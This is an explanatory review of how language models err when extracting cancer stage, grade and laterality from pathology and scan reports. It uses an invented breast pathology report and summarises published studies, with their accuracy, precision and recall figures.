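# Errors in cancer stage, grade and laterality when language models extract facts from medical records

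## What stage, grade and laterality mean, and how language models extract them

In cancer care, extraction means turning free text, such as a pathology report, a scan report or a clinic note, into named fields with values, such as "grade: 3" or "side: left". Health authorities record cancer cases in databases called cancer registries, and trained staff have traditionally extracted the data for them by hand. Hospitals, registries and researchers now also use large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. *Large Language Model Applications for Health Information Extraction in Oncology*, by Chen, Alnassar and colleagues, covers 24 studies up to June 2024. Eighteen tested versions of BERT, an older kind of language model that mostly labels text instead of writing it, and six tested ChatGPT. The models save labour, but they sometimes invent values,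 miss them, or attach them to the wrong tumour.

Here is an invented report on a woman who has had surgery on both breasts.

> Surgical pathology report, 14 March 2026
>
> Clinical details: core biopsy of left breast, 2 February 2026, invasive carcinoma, grade 2. CT: 9 mm liver lesion, possibly a metastasis.
>
> A. Left breast, mastectomy: invasive ductal carcinoma, 24 mm. Nottingham score 8/9, grade 3.
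>
> B. Left axillary lymph nodes: metastatic carcinoma in 2 of 12 nodes, largest deposit 6 mm.
>
> C. Right breast, excision: invasive ductal carcinoma, 7 mm.
>
> Stage, left breast: pT2 pN1a.

If the task is to copy only what the pathologist wrote about the surgical specimens, and to treat a "possible" finding as unconfirmed, the correct record looks like this:

| Field | Left tumour | Right tumour |
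|---|---|---|
| Laterality | left | right |
| Size | 24 mm | 7 mm |
| Grade | 3 | not stated |
| T category | pT2 | not stated |
| N category | pN1a | not stated |
| M category | not stated | not stated |
| Distant metastatic site | not stated | not stated |
| Stage group | not stated | not stated |

Nine of the sixteen cells hold "not stated", and all nine are right.

### The clinical terms

Stage summarises how far a cancer has spread. Doctors usually derive it from the TNM system, which the National Cancer Institute's patient guide, *Cancer Staging*, describes as the most widely used staging system. T describes the size and extent of the main tumour, from T1 to T4, and helps a surgeon judge how large an operation to do. N describes cancer in nearby lymph nodes and helps doctors decide whether to treat that area as well. M records whether the cancer has spread to distant parts of the body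 (M0 if not, M1 if so), which affects whether treatment aims to cure the cancer or control it. A small letter after the number can subdivide a category, like the "a" in pN1a. For many cancers, doctors then combine T, N and M into a stage group from 0 to IV, which helps them estimate survival, plan treatment and look for suitable trials.

The "p" in pT2 stands for pathological. Doctors assign a clinical stage before surgery, from examination and imaging, and it guides the choice of first treatment. MyPathologyReport's *What is TNM staging?* calls the clinical stage an estimate. A pathologist assigns the pathological stage after examining the removed tissue under a microscope, and it guides care after the operation. The two stages can differ for the same tumour without either being wrong, so a record that drops the prefix loses information. The National Cancer Institute explains that a cancer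 keeps the stage it had at diagnosis even if it later spreads. If a clinic note two years later describes liver metastases, a stage II cancer is still stage II, and the metastases belong in the record under their own date.

Grade is separate from stage. An archived National Cancer Institute fact sheet describes it as how closely the cancer cells resemble normal ones, which helps doctors judge how fast the tumour may grow and whether to add drug treatment. In breast cancer, pathologists commonly use the Nottingham system, scoring three features of the tissue from 1 to 3 each and adding the scores. A total of 8 or 9 is grade 3, which can appear in a report as "grade 3", "Grade III", "8/9" or "poorly differentiated". *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Breast Cancer Recurrence Prediction* (2026), which used hand-written rules instead of a language model, had to rank these forms, putting explicit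 Nottingham grades and scores first and using Roman numerals as a fallback.

Laterality is the side of the body on which the tumour lies, which can be left, right or both. The surgeon and the radiotherapy team need it to know where to work. A metastatic site is an organ to which the cancer has spread, such as the liver or bone, and it helps determine which local treatments are possible. The phrase "metastatic carcinoma" in specimen B can mislead, because it describes cancer in the armpit nodes, which counts under N and is not evidence of distant spread.

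The table involves two different tasks, copying and inference. Reading "pT2" and writing pT2 is copying. The pathologist gave no T category for the right tumour, so writing T1b means inferring it from the 7 mm size using the breast staging rules. Whether "T1b" is correct depends on what the people who built the system asked for. *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (Mallick and Roy, 2026) defined its T and N fields as the category transcribed from the report, so a category that a model derived counted as an error.

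### From report to database

Extraction starts with getting the text. Recent reports usually come from the hospital's record system as typed text. Older ones may be scans, which optical character recognition software has to convert to text, and any digit it misreads is already wrong when it reaches the model. Length can also be a problem. The 1,113 mouth cancer reports that Mallick and Roy used had a median of 2,102 characters, roughly a page, but some of the about 256,000 breast cancer notes used in *Extracting Breast Cancer Phenotypes from Clinical Notes* (2026) were too long to feed directly to a model on the hospital's own hardware.

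Software then joins the text to a prompt, the written instructions for the model. A very plain prompt, such as the one in *Extracting Breast Cancer Phenotypes from Clinical Notes*, tells the model to extract the stage, the T, N and M values and the grade, and to mark anything absent from the note as null, the computing term for an empty value. The prompt in *Leveraging Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Interpretable Pancreatic Cystic Lesion Feature Extraction* (Rasromani, Kang and colleagues, 2025) runs to several pages. It defines which cyst to describe when a scan shows several (the one with the most worrying features, or failing that the largest), which section of the report to follow when sections conflict, and how to translate particular words, so that a cyst in the "uncinate process" is recorded as "head". Developers can also ask the model to write out its reasoning first. *Evaluating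 Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) used two kinds of prompt for sarcoma reports, one for output alone and one for reasoning followed by output.

The output is normally JSON, a text format for pairs of names and values. Many systems restrict it to a schema, which lists the fields and the values each may take, so that "grade" can only be 1, 2 or 3. OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, the documentation for one such feature, notes that output that fits the schema can still contain mistakes.

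A second program parses the JSON (splits the text back into fields) and tidies the values. In Mallick and Roy's study, the text-generating models copied a measurement such as "1.2 cm" and ordinary code sorted it into a size band. The values then go into a database, where "grade 3" looks the same whether a pathologist wrote it or a model supplied it, unless someone has also stored the sentence it came from.

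### Why "not stated" has to be an answer

Pathologists leave out some details because another report covers them or because nobody could assess them. In Mallick and Roy's reference records, the grade was missing for 80 of the 1,113 reports (7%), the T category for 118 (11%) and the depth of invasion for 370 (33%). A schema can force the model to fill these gaps. OpenAI's feature requires every field to appear in the output, and a field can be blank only if the developer includes null among its permitted values. If the developer lists only grades 1, 2 and 3, the model has to give the right tumour in the invented report a grade. OpenAI also warns that because the model always tries to follow the schema, it can hallucinate when the input is unrelated to the fields.

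A model that is allowed to leave a field blank may still fill it in. Mallick and Roy tested a system called Nimble 9B, which picks an answer from a fixed list instead of writing text. Its list for the T category included "Not reported". They ran it on a sample of 200 reports, asking two questions at a time. Nimble was right on 99.4% of the 170 reports where the reference record held a T category. Its accuracy over all 200 was 85%, which works out to one correct answer among the 30 reports with no T category. In most of the others it supplied a category anyway. Another model in the study, Tev1 4B, scored 99% on the same 200 reports, so the 30 blanks were not an oddity of the reference records.

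"Not stated" is also different from TX and M0. TX means that the main tumour could not be measured, and M0 means that the cancer has not spread to other parts of the body; both are findings. If a system fills an empty M field with M0, a patient whose scans are unfinished is recorded as having no spread. Filling gaps with a negative answer is common and sometimes reasonable. Rasromani and colleagues told their models to enter "false" for a nodule in the cyst wall if the radiologist did not mention one, presumably because radiologists tend to mention them. But nobody can later tell whether the radiologist reported that there was no nodule or did not mention one.

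### Kinds of error

Rasromani and colleagues sorted extraction errors into nine categories, and their scheme applies well to tumours. Five kinds of error matter most for stage, grade and laterality, and a model can make all of them when reading the invented report. Misattribution has two rows in the table because a model can assign a value to the wrong tumour or the wrong date.

| Error | Model's output | What the pathologist wrote |
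|---|---|---|
| Hallucination: a value without support in the source | right tumour, grade 1 | no grade for the right tumour |
| Omission: a fact in the source that the output lacks | left tumour, N not stated | pN1a |
| Misattribution to the wrong tumour | right tumour, grade 3 | grade 3, for the left tumour |
| Misattribution to the wrong date | left tumour at surgery, grade 2 | grade 2 for the February biopsy, grade 3 at surgery |
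| False certainty | metastatic site: liver | "possibly a metastasis" |
| Invalid value | left tumour, grade 8 | score 8/9, which is grade 3 |

Rasromani and colleagues' scheme has three more categories: errors of calculation, such as a wrong interval between two scans; errors of clinical reasoning; and conflicts within the report, where the radiologist gives 25 mm in one section and 20 mm in another and the model has to choose between them.

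Misattribution deserves its own name because the most obvious check, searching the report for the extracted value, does not catch it. Someone who searches the invented report for "grade 3" will find it. In their analysis of errors on pancreatic scans, Rasromani and colleagues observed no hallucinations, and at least 94.5% of the passages that the models quoted as evidence matched the report exactly. Picking or counting the wrong cysts was still among the most common errors, along with faulty clinical reasoning. *BURExtract-Llama* (2024) describes similar errors in an earlier system for breast ultrasound, which sometimes skipped a lesion, gave one lesion's values to another, or returned "N/A" for a value that was in the report.

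False certainty is the least consistently defined category, because it depends on the rule each team writes for recording uncertain findings. Rasromani and colleagues count it as an error to record duct communication as present when the radiologist wrote that the cyst "may communicate with the duct", yet their own prompt tells the model to answer "yes" to "possibly ductal communication". Another team could reasonably record the liver lesion in the invented report as "suspected" if its schema had that value.

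Hallucination has a wider meaning in medicine generally. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) counts any model output as a medical hallucination if it could change a decision about a patient's care and is false, illogical or without support in reliable medical evidence. That definition suits a chatbot giving medical advice, but extraction is judged against the source text. If the pathologist typed the wrong side, a model that copies it has extracted correctly, though the patient is still in danger. If a model guesses that the right-sided tumour is grade 1, the guess is a hallucination even if a later review of the slides finds grade 1.

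Errors also differ in severity. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked notes that a model had written from consultation transcripts. Errors counted as major if they could change the diagnosis or management. The doctors found 191 hallucinated sentences, 84 of them major, and 1,712 omitted sentences, 286 of them major. A smaller share of the omissions was major, but major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. The notes summarized primary care visits, so these rates are weak evidence about pathology reports, but they suggest that a study that counts only hallucinations will miss many major errors.

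### How researchers score the output

Researchers score a model against a reference standard, a set of human-made answers that they treat as correct. Mallick and Roy used a clinical database that staff had filled in during routine care and that a clinician and a pathologist had checked against the reports. Rasromani and colleagues had a radiology resident and a medical student label 285 reports under a senior radiologist. Such standards contain errors. Twenty-three of the records in Mallick and Roy's database contained at least one contradiction, and when three radiologists sorted 100 of the pancreatic reports by risk, they disagreed on seven.

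Suppose a model extracts grade from 100 reports, of which 80 contain a grade and 20 do not, by the reference standard. For the 80, the model returns the right grade 72 times, a wrong one 4 times and a blank 4 times. For the other 20, it correctly returns a blank 12 times and a grade that isn't in the report 8 times. In total, it returns 84 grades.

- Recall is the share of true facts that the model found: 72 / 80 = 0.90.
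- Precision is the share of reported facts that are true: 72 / 84 = 0.86.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.88.

Omissions lower recall, and hallucinations lower precision. Accuracy is 84 out of 100 if a correct blank counts as a correct answer. If the researchers had tested only the 80 reports that contain a grade, accuracy would have been 90% and they would have missed the eight invented grades.

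Missing values can also inflate a model's accuracy. Tumour thickness was missing for 64% of Mallick and Roy's reports, so a program that always answered "not stated" would have scored 64% on that field. *Leveraging large language models for structured information extraction from pathology reports* (2025) helps readers account for this by giving the share of reports that mention each feature beside its accuracy figure.

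Some systems attach a probability to each answer. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the answers are correct. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 answers a probability of 90%, about 90 of them are correct.

### Why a model can fill a blank

A language model generates the most likely continuation of a text. After "grade:" in a breast cancer record, the most likely continuation is a grade, because a grade nearly always follows it in the model's training text. This process includes no separate step to check whether the pathologist gave one. The report in the prompt changes the probabilities, usually enough to produce the correct answer, but when the report contains no grade, the model can still generate one from the pattern in its training text.

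Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual tests then reward guessing. If a test gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. In Mallick and Roy's data, a model with no information about the tumours could get 63% of the recorded grades right by always answering "moderately differentiated". Scoring a correct blank as a correct answer reduces this reward, but only in the extraction test itself, and a general-purpose model has already learned to guess by then.

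*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, a 2026 paper on measuring perceived reliability, gives two other explanations. The first is that training on human ratings can favour answers that people like over answers that are true. The second is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, although this does not mean that the rate on one-page pathology reports must be high. The SHS paper also cites contrary evidence that larger models can estimate their own uncertainty well enough to be useful, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

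## Tests of copying: stage, grade and side from a single report

In the simplest test of extraction, researchers give a model one report and ask only for facts written in it. Mallick and Roy ran one of the most detailed tests of this kind in October 2026, using mouth cancer reports from Tata Medical Center, a cancer hospital in Kolkata.

### Four models on 1,113 mouth cancer reports

Mallick and Roy started with 1,194 reports on patients who had surgery between 2012 and 2020. They removed 23 because the tumour lay outside the mouth, and 58 because the report stated fewer than five of the 25 facts they wanted to extract. Removing the 58 probably made the test easier, since sparse reports have the most missing facts that a model could wrongly fill in. Fifteen of the 25 facts described the main tumour, including its side, grade, depth and margins. Seven covered the lymph nodes, and three covered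 staging: the T category, the N category and the edition of the staging manual.

Two of the four models, GLM-5.3-flash and Qwen3.5 9B, write their answers as text. The other two, Tev1 4B and Nimble 9B, are decision models, a type introduced in September 2026. A decision model picks one option from a fixed list and gives a probability for every option. GLM ran in the cloud, and the other three ran on a single local computer. All four were new at the time, but none was among the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

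| Model | Type | Fields correct | Reports with all 25 fields correct | Involved margins found (of 33) | Tumours deeper than 10 mm found (of 327) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash | writes text | 98.6% | 73.3% | 31 | 326 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | writes text | 91.8% | 5.7% | 23 | 327 |
| Tev1 4B | picks options | 91.7% | 10.0% | 16 | 167 |
| Nimble 9B | picks options | 86.2% | 1.8% | 25 | 274 |

Grade and T category were easy to copy. Tev1 got the grade right in 99.6% of reports, which is four or five errors in 1,113, and the T category right in 99.2%. Both results matched GLM's. Side was harder, with Tev1 scoring 95.7% and Nimble 94.6%. Both scores again matched GLM's.

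Margins were much harder for every system except GLM. A margin is the cut edge of the removed tissue, and an involved margin means that cancer reaches the edge, so some may remain in the patient. Only 33 reports described an involved margin. Tev1 found 16 of them and Qwen found 23. When Mallick and Roy also counted close margins, where the tumour comes within 5 mm of the edge, Qwen found only about 72 of 207. Nimble reported too many, calling the margin close or involved in 424 reports. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance on margins because always answering "clear" would score 81%.

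### Errors that follow a pattern

Most of the decision models' errors were systematic. Nimble made the worst of them on the T category, which it got right in only 48.8% of reports. It labelled 194 of the 332 T2 tumours T0, meaning no sign of a main tumour. It also labelled 76 of the 164 T3 tumours Tis, meaning cancer cells that have not grown beyond the surface layer, and 73 of the 211 T1 tumours TX. A registry that loaded these answers would list those 194 patients with mouth cancer as having no main tumour, and its database would accept every entry because T0 and Tis are valid categories.

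Mallick and Roy noticed that each of these wrong answers was three places above the right one in the list of options. They suspected the order of the list, so they reversed it, shuffled it and took out TX, T0 and Tis, but accuracy hardly changed. The cause was the number of questions in each request. In the main test they had sent all 25 questions together. When they sent two at a time for the sample of 200 reports described earlier, Nimble's accuracy on the T category rose from 49% to 85%. Tev1's T answers did not change.

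Nimble processed about five and a half times as much text per question as Tev1. Mallick and Roy infer that the software put the whole question list into every prompt, so that the options for different questions competed, but they did not inspect the software to confirm this. Whatever the cause, a hospital could get excellent results when testing Nimble with two questions at a time, then find half of the T categories wrong when sending 25 at a time in daily use.

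Tev1's worst error was about bone. Surgeons removed no bone from 532 of the patients, so the right answer for those reports was "bone not resected". Tev1 never chose that option and answered "not involved" instead, which means that a pathologist examined the bone and found no cancer. Its accuracy on this field was 50.3%, but it gave its answers a mean probability of 0.845, so its confidence was little help in finding the mistakes. Filling an empty M field with M0 is a similar error, because it also adds a reassuring finding to the database that nobody made.

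Depth of invasion is how far a tumour has grown down into the tissue. Tev1 also missed 160 (49%) of the 327 tumours deeper than 10 mm, and it put 143 of those in the band below, 5 to 10 mm. Mallick and Roy attribute this to the way a decision model works. It has to find the measurement, convert the units and compare the result with the limits of each band in a single step. The two text-writing models only had to copy the measurement, and ordinary code then converted the units and chose the band.

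A missed depth can change the T category. Under the eighth edition of the American Joint Committee on Cancer's staging manual, a mouth tumour deeper than 10 mm is at least T3. A tumour 30 mm across and 12 mm deep is therefore T3, but if the database records the depth as "5 to 10 mm", anyone who works out the category from the database will get T2. In most reports the pathologist had written the T category and Tev1 copied it correctly, so the record would show a correct T3 beside a depth that contradicts it. The danger is greatest for the 118 reports without a T category, and for researchers who restage older cases under the newer rules.

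### Accuracy per field and accuracy per report

GLM was right on 98.6% of fields, but 27% of its reports contained at least one error. A report is fully correct only if all 25 answers are right. If each answer has a 0.986 chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 25 are right is

0.986²⁵ ≈ 0.70.

The measured share of reports without errors was 73.3%, slightly higher than calculated, probably because errors tend to cluster in difficult reports. GLM made roughly 390 errors in about 297 of the 1,113 reports.

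For the other models, the same calculation overestimates the share of fully correct reports. Qwen's accuracy of 0.918 gives a predicted share of about 12%, but only 5.7% of its reports were fully correct. The calculation assumes that all fields are equally hard, but Qwen was right only 39.9% of the time on one field, the pattern in which the tumour invades the surrounding tissue. No more than 39.9% of its reports could therefore be fully correct, however well it did on the other 24 fields.

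How much this matters depends on how many fields a researcher needs. One who needs only grade, T category and side from Tev1 can multiply its three accuracies (0.996 × 0.992 × 0.957) and expect all three to be right in about 95% of reports. Most of the errors would be in side.

Experienced staff who extract data by hand also make errors. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* (Shankar, Sundar and colleagues, 2026), a review of nine studies of breast pathology reports, cites error rates of 5 to 20% for them. One of the nine studies, by Liu and colleagues, counted a report as correct only if every field was right. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that the team had trained for the task got 91.5% of reports fully right, GPT-4 without such training got 84.0%, and human readers got 75.5%. These percentages reflect a stricter measure than the 96 or 97% reported in some other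 studies of breast pathology reports.

### Bad scans, contradictory reports and wrong reference answers

Some errors arise before the text reaches the model. *A software pipeline for medical information extraction with large language models* (Wiest, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) describes free software that hospitals can run on their own computers without programming. The team tested it on 100 bowel cancer reports from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American research collection that many studies in this field use. They used Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta released in 2024 and that is now several generations old.

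Llama got the T category right in 89% of reports, the N category in 92% and the M category in 82%. Wiest and colleagues then reviewed the errors report by report and found that some of the reference answers were wrong. Correcting those answers raised accuracy for T to 90% and did not change it for N or M. Accuracy rose most, from 86% to 91%, for whether the surgical margin was free of tumour, where over a third of the apparent errors were mistakes in the reference answers.

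Other reports were contradictory. One pathologist had written both "M0" and "MX", and the model returned M0. Another had described a margin as negative with carcinoma less than 1 mm from it, which many doctors would call positive. Neither report contains one clearly correct value to copy, but a reference standard can hold only one value per field. Somebody has to choose that value, and the model loses a point if it returns a different one.

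In four cases the software that converts scans into text misread the page. It turned "N1" into "N:" and the Roman numerals "I/IV" for the positive lymph nodes into "1/9". The model copied the faulty text. By the definition used here it did not hallucinate, since the text it received contained "1/9", but the patient's record is still wrong. When Wiest and colleagues reran the test with a different text-recognition program, accuracy on the M category rose from 82% to 88%. Many hospitals would gain less from changing the model, which suggests that anyone working with old scans should check the text conversion first.

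High average accuracy on margins can hide frequent errors on the less common answers. Llama was 86% accurate on this field, but its false positive rate was 93%, so it nearly always answered "tumour-free" when the reference answer was anything else. The published rates imply that there were about 14 such reports and that Llama got about 13 of them wrong. After the reference standard was corrected, it got about 8 of 9 wrong. These numbers are small, but they agree with Mallick and Roy's finding that Tev1 and Qwen missed many of the unusual margins, which matter most to the patient.

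The T category shows a milder version of the problem, with an accuracy of 89% but an F1 score of only 0.57. The most likely reason is that Wiest and colleagues averaged the F1 score over the categories, which gives rare categories as much weight as common ones, and that the model did badly on the rare ones.

Reference standards can also favour a model. *Leveraging large language models for structured information extraction from pathology reports*, the 2025 study that gave the share of reports mentioning each feature, scored GPT-4o at 96.1% and a human annotator at 95.4%. Shankar and colleagues point out that the study's reference answers came from resolving conflicts between GPT-4o and the same kind of human annotation. When GPT-4o and the annotator made the same mistake, there was no conflict to resolve, so the mistake was counted as correct.

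Testing on invented reports also inflates results. In a study by Hart and colleagues, included in the review, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99.0% on 864 constructed test cases and 87.7% on real reports. Across models, the drop ranged from 11 to 32 percentage points. Hart and colleagues had marked only the facts present in the real reports, so the 87.7% reflects how many of those facts the model found and does not account for values it invented.

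### Precision against recall

A model can miss facts or report false ones, and reducing one kind of error often increases the other. Jain, Annambhotla and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction*, measured both kinds of error in extracting tumour size and three biomarkers from 532 breast cancer reports in The Cancer Genome Atlas. The biomarkers were the oestrogen receptor, the progesterone receptor and HER2, which are proteins in or on the cancer cells that doctors use to choose drugs.

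The models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. All are small models from 2024 and 2025 and are much less capable than the current leading models, but a hospital with hundreds of thousands of reports might still choose such a model because it is cheap.

With a plain prompt, GPT-5 nano was right about 69% of the tumour sizes it reported (precision) but found only 51% of those it should have (recall). GPT-4o mini's main problem with HER2 was false findings rather than missed ones, with precision below 60% on simple prompts. Asking the models to set out the evidence step by step before answering helped a great deal, raising Gemini's F1 score on HER2 from 54% with a plain prompt to 86%.

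Jain and colleagues then used the three biomarkers to find triple-negative breast cancer, an aggressive type in which all three are negative. The reports contained 53 such cancers. The best combination, GPT-4o mini with the step-by-step prompt, flagged 47 patients, 45 of them correctly, and missed 8, for a precision of 96% and a recall of 85%.

Recall is lower partly because the model has to get three facts right for each patient. If it finds each negative result 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will find all three 86% of the time. Software failures can also lower recall. When Jain and colleagues' program could not read part of a model's output, it entered "not reported", which could remove the patient from the triple-negative group.

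Whether 96% precision and 85% recall is a good result depends on the use. A researcher assembling a group of patients may accept two false entries among 47. But a search for every patient who could join a drug trial would miss 8 of 53, and nobody could detect the omissions from the resulting list alone. Jain and colleagues conclude that this miss rate rules out use without a pathologist's review.

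Tumour size was the hardest of the four fields, with a best accuracy of 83%, even though the task was only to place the tumour in one of three size bands. Pathologists write the same size as "2.3 cm" or "23 mm", and one report may contain measurements of several tumours, so the model has to select the right one. In breast cancer, the T category depends mainly on tumour size.

### Grade

Nearly all the Kolkata reports described a single tumour. They gave the grade in a standard phrase such as "moderately differentiated", and Tev1 almost never got the grade wrong. Breast reports are harder because they can contain more than one kind of grade.

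For *A comparative study of zero-shot inference with large language models*, Sushil, Zack and colleagues (2024) labelled 769 breast pathology reports from the University of California, San Francisco and tested GPT-4 on 100 of them. Its average F1 score over 13 tasks was 0.83, compared with 0.75 for the best of the older programs they trained on labelled reports. GPT-4 is now outdated, but its main error on grade is easy to repeat. When a report gave no overall grade, it returned the nuclear grade.

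Nuclear grade describes only how abnormal the cell nuclei look. In the Nottingham system, the nuclear score is one of three that are added together to determine the overall grade. If the nuclei score 3 and the other two features score 2 and 1, the total is 6, which is grade 2. A model that copies "nuclear grade 3" into the grade field has overstated the grade.

People find grade difficult too. Sushil and colleagues' annotators, medical students and oncology fellows, applied the instructions for grade inconsistently and disagreed about which specimen was the most aggressive when a report described several. Because the annotators did not fully agree on the answers, there is a limit to how high a model can score on such a field.

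Training a model for the task can help. In *Multi-Task LLM with LoRA Fine-Tuning for Automated Cancer Staging and Biomarker Extraction*, Shao, Khan and colleagues (2026) replaced the part of Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, that writes text with seven classifiers, one each for T, N, M, grade and three biomarkers. Each classifier chooses from a fixed list, so it cannot return an invalid value such as "grade 8". They trained the model on most of a set of 10,677 breast reports and tested it on a tenth of the set, where its average F1 score was 0.976.

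That figure probably overstates the model's performance somewhat. Shao and colleagues used text-matching rules both to draft the reference answers and to put hints, such as "T_hint: pT1c", into the model's input. Experts then audited 70% of the reports, but if a rule misread one of the others, the same error could appear in both the hint and the reference answer. The test reports also came from the same collection as the training reports, so the score does not show how well the model would handle reports written in another hospital's style.

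General-purpose models from late 2025 did less well in a small test. *Large Language Model Morphology-to-Genotype Inference for Microsatellite Instability* (Mimna V M, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 on 50 bowel cancer reports through their public websites in January 2026. On a group of five fields that included grade, ChatGPT was right 85.0% of the time and Gemini 88.5%. On T, N and M, ChatGPT scored 74.4% and Gemini 78.2%. Both models sometimes gave a margin status that the report did not contain, although they were instructed to write "not reported".

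These staging results are far below the 99% that Tev1 reached on the T category in Kolkata, and the difference is unlikely to come from the models alone, since Tev1 is tiny by comparison. The reports came from many hospitals, and pathology reports often omit the M category. The scoring is also hard to interpret, because three staging fields in each of 50 reports should give 150 answers, and no whole number out of 150 gives 74.4%. The percentage seems to be based on fewer answers.

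*AI for Automatic Synoptic Reporting*, a Stanford project, offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It covers 615 structured forms for lung cancer operations. The team removed the structured summary from each pathology report and had a model fill in the form from the rest. All three models (an open version of GPT with 20 billion parameters, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout) did worst on staging and on the group of fields that includes grade.

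The Stanford team scored answers by how similar their wording was to the reference, which works poorly for grade. If the reference is "grade 3", this method could give a high score to "grade 2", which is wrong, and a low score to "poorly differentiated", which can mean the same thing. No pathologist had checked that the remaining text contained the answers, so some apparent failures may have been cases where the model was right to leave the answer blank.

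For the newest models, the evidence on grade measures agreement between extractions. In *One state, many questions*, Ge and Qiu (2026) used gpt-6-luna, from OpenAI's current GPT-6 family, to extract grade and seven other fields from 8,138 reports as labels for a study of microscope images. They required a word-for-word quotation to support each value. Agreement with a second, independent extraction ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 across the fields on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is encouraging, but two extractions can make the same mistake, such as taking a nuclear grade for the overall grade.

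### Laterality

In the Kolkata study, Tev1 made about 48 errors on side and only four or five on grade, even though side looks like the easiest field. It has only a few possible values, and a report on a paired organ nearly always gives one. Some of the errors on side may be faults in the database or in the question. When a tumour of the tongue crosses the midline, the choice between "left", "central" and "bilateral" is partly a matter of judgement. Three quite different models had similar scores, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

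Most of the errors that researchers have examined individually are omissions. *Large Language Model Approach for Zero-Shot Information Extraction and Clustering* (Yamagishi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) tested a Japanese version of Llama 2 7B on 135 lung scan reports. Nine radiologists had each described the same 15 patients, so the reports varied more in wording than in content. The model had to extract the tumour's size, its side and whether it lay in the upper part of the lung, the lower part or the hilum, where the airways and blood vessels enter.

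It made 23 errors on side or position, and in all 23 cases the radiologist had written the information down.

| Error on side or position | Reports |
|---|---|
| Side left blank | 9 |
| Position left blank | 5 |
| Both left blank | 8 |
| Wrong position | 1 |
| Wrong side | 0 |

The model left the side blank in 17 reports, or 13%, and never gave the wrong one, but it invented a tumor size in 22 reports that gave none. Because its errors differed by field, a single "hallucination rate" would not describe its performance on either. The model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which is small and dates from 2023, so the 13% is a poor estimate of what a current model would do. A simple word-matching program did much worse and got side and position right in only 46 reports.

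Fisher, Lakshmi and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline*, used a much stronger model, GPT-5 from 2025, to study lymphoedema, a swelling of the limbs that can follow cancer treatment. They gave the model a series of notes for each patient instead of a single report, and had it summarise the notes before extracting anything. They used separate yes-or-no fields for the right leg, left leg, right arm and left arm. With a single "side" field, a model can write "left" and omit that the right is affected too.

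Reviewers checked the model's answers for 25 patients against the original notes. Both arm fields were right for every patient, and each leg field was right for 24. With so few patients, an observed 96% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 80% to 99%. In an earlier check of 50 patient summaries, the reviewers found one error, again an omission about side, in which the summary did not mention one of two affected legs. The reviewers could see the model's answers while checking, which may have made them more inclined to agree.

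Results are less favourable for billing codes. *Assessing Large Language Models for Clinical Coding in Hand Surgery*, published in the *Journal of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons* in August 2026, studied 90 hand surgery records. According to *In a coding study, AI hit 91.5% on CPT* (2026), an article from HCC Buddy, a company that makes tools for medical coders, ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4.0 and Gemini chose the right code for the operation 91.5% of the time but the right diagnosis code only 23.9% of the time. The most common error in the diagnosis codes was a missing or wrong side.

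For example, the code for carpal tunnel syndrome, a trapped nerve at the wrist, depends on the side. It is G56.01 for the right, G56.02 for the left, G56.03 for both and G56.00 when the side is unspecified. A model that recognises the disease but picks G56.00 is marked wrong, even though it missed only the side. The model also has to recall the code as well as find the side, so the task tests more than copying. Telling the models to pay attention to side improved their accuracy, while other changes to the prompt made no meaningful difference. HCC Buddy gives the improvement only as "40%", which could mean an increase to 40% or by 40%. ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0 are long out of date, so the result is better evidence of which detail a model is likely to drop than of how often current models drop it.

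Models in these studies swapped left and right less often than they left the side out, but few of the studies included reports in which a swap is likely. Swaps are a risk mainly when a report uses both "left" and "right" for different things. Mouth cancer reports, for example, give the side of the tumour and the side of the neck from which the surgeon removed lymph nodes, and Mallick and Roy had to instruct their models to use the side of the tumour and ignore the neck.

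Reports on both breasts or on many specimens are harder still. The pathologist usually writes the side once, in the specimen heading, and may not repeat it in the paragraph describing the tissue. The model has to connect "grade 3" with a heading some distance away, when the report also contains an almost identical paragraph about the other breast. If it chooses the wrong heading, it misattributes the grade to the other breast.

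A high average accuracy can hide mix-ups in reports that describe tumours on both sides. If 5% of a hospital's breast reports are of this kind, and a model mixes up the sides in half of them but makes no other mistakes, its accuracy on side would be 97.5%. It would still do no better than chance for the patients with tumours on both sides. None of the studies above gives a separate score for such reports. Liu and colleagues come closest, since their task included the cancer type on each side of the body, where human readers got only 75.5% of reports fully right. Position within the organ seems to be harder than side, as one study in Shankar and colleagues' review found an accuracy of only 63.8% for tumour location.

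One remedy is to separate the sides before extracting anything. *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Breast Cancer Recurrence Prediction* describes a program that uses hand-written rules to split each report at headings such as "Left Breast" and "Right Breast", then searches each piece for grade and biomarkers. The same split would work before a language model extracts the facts. It depends on clear headings, and a sentence that compares the two breasts will end up in only one of the pieces.

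### What a single report leaves out

A model could copy every report perfectly and still produce a wrong cancer record. The M category, which records distant spread, is often missing or contradictory in pathology reports because a pathologist who examines a piece of bowel can rarely tell whether the cancer has reached the liver. The evidence is usually in scans and clinic notes, sometimes written months later. Mallick and Roy did not include the M category among their 25 fields.

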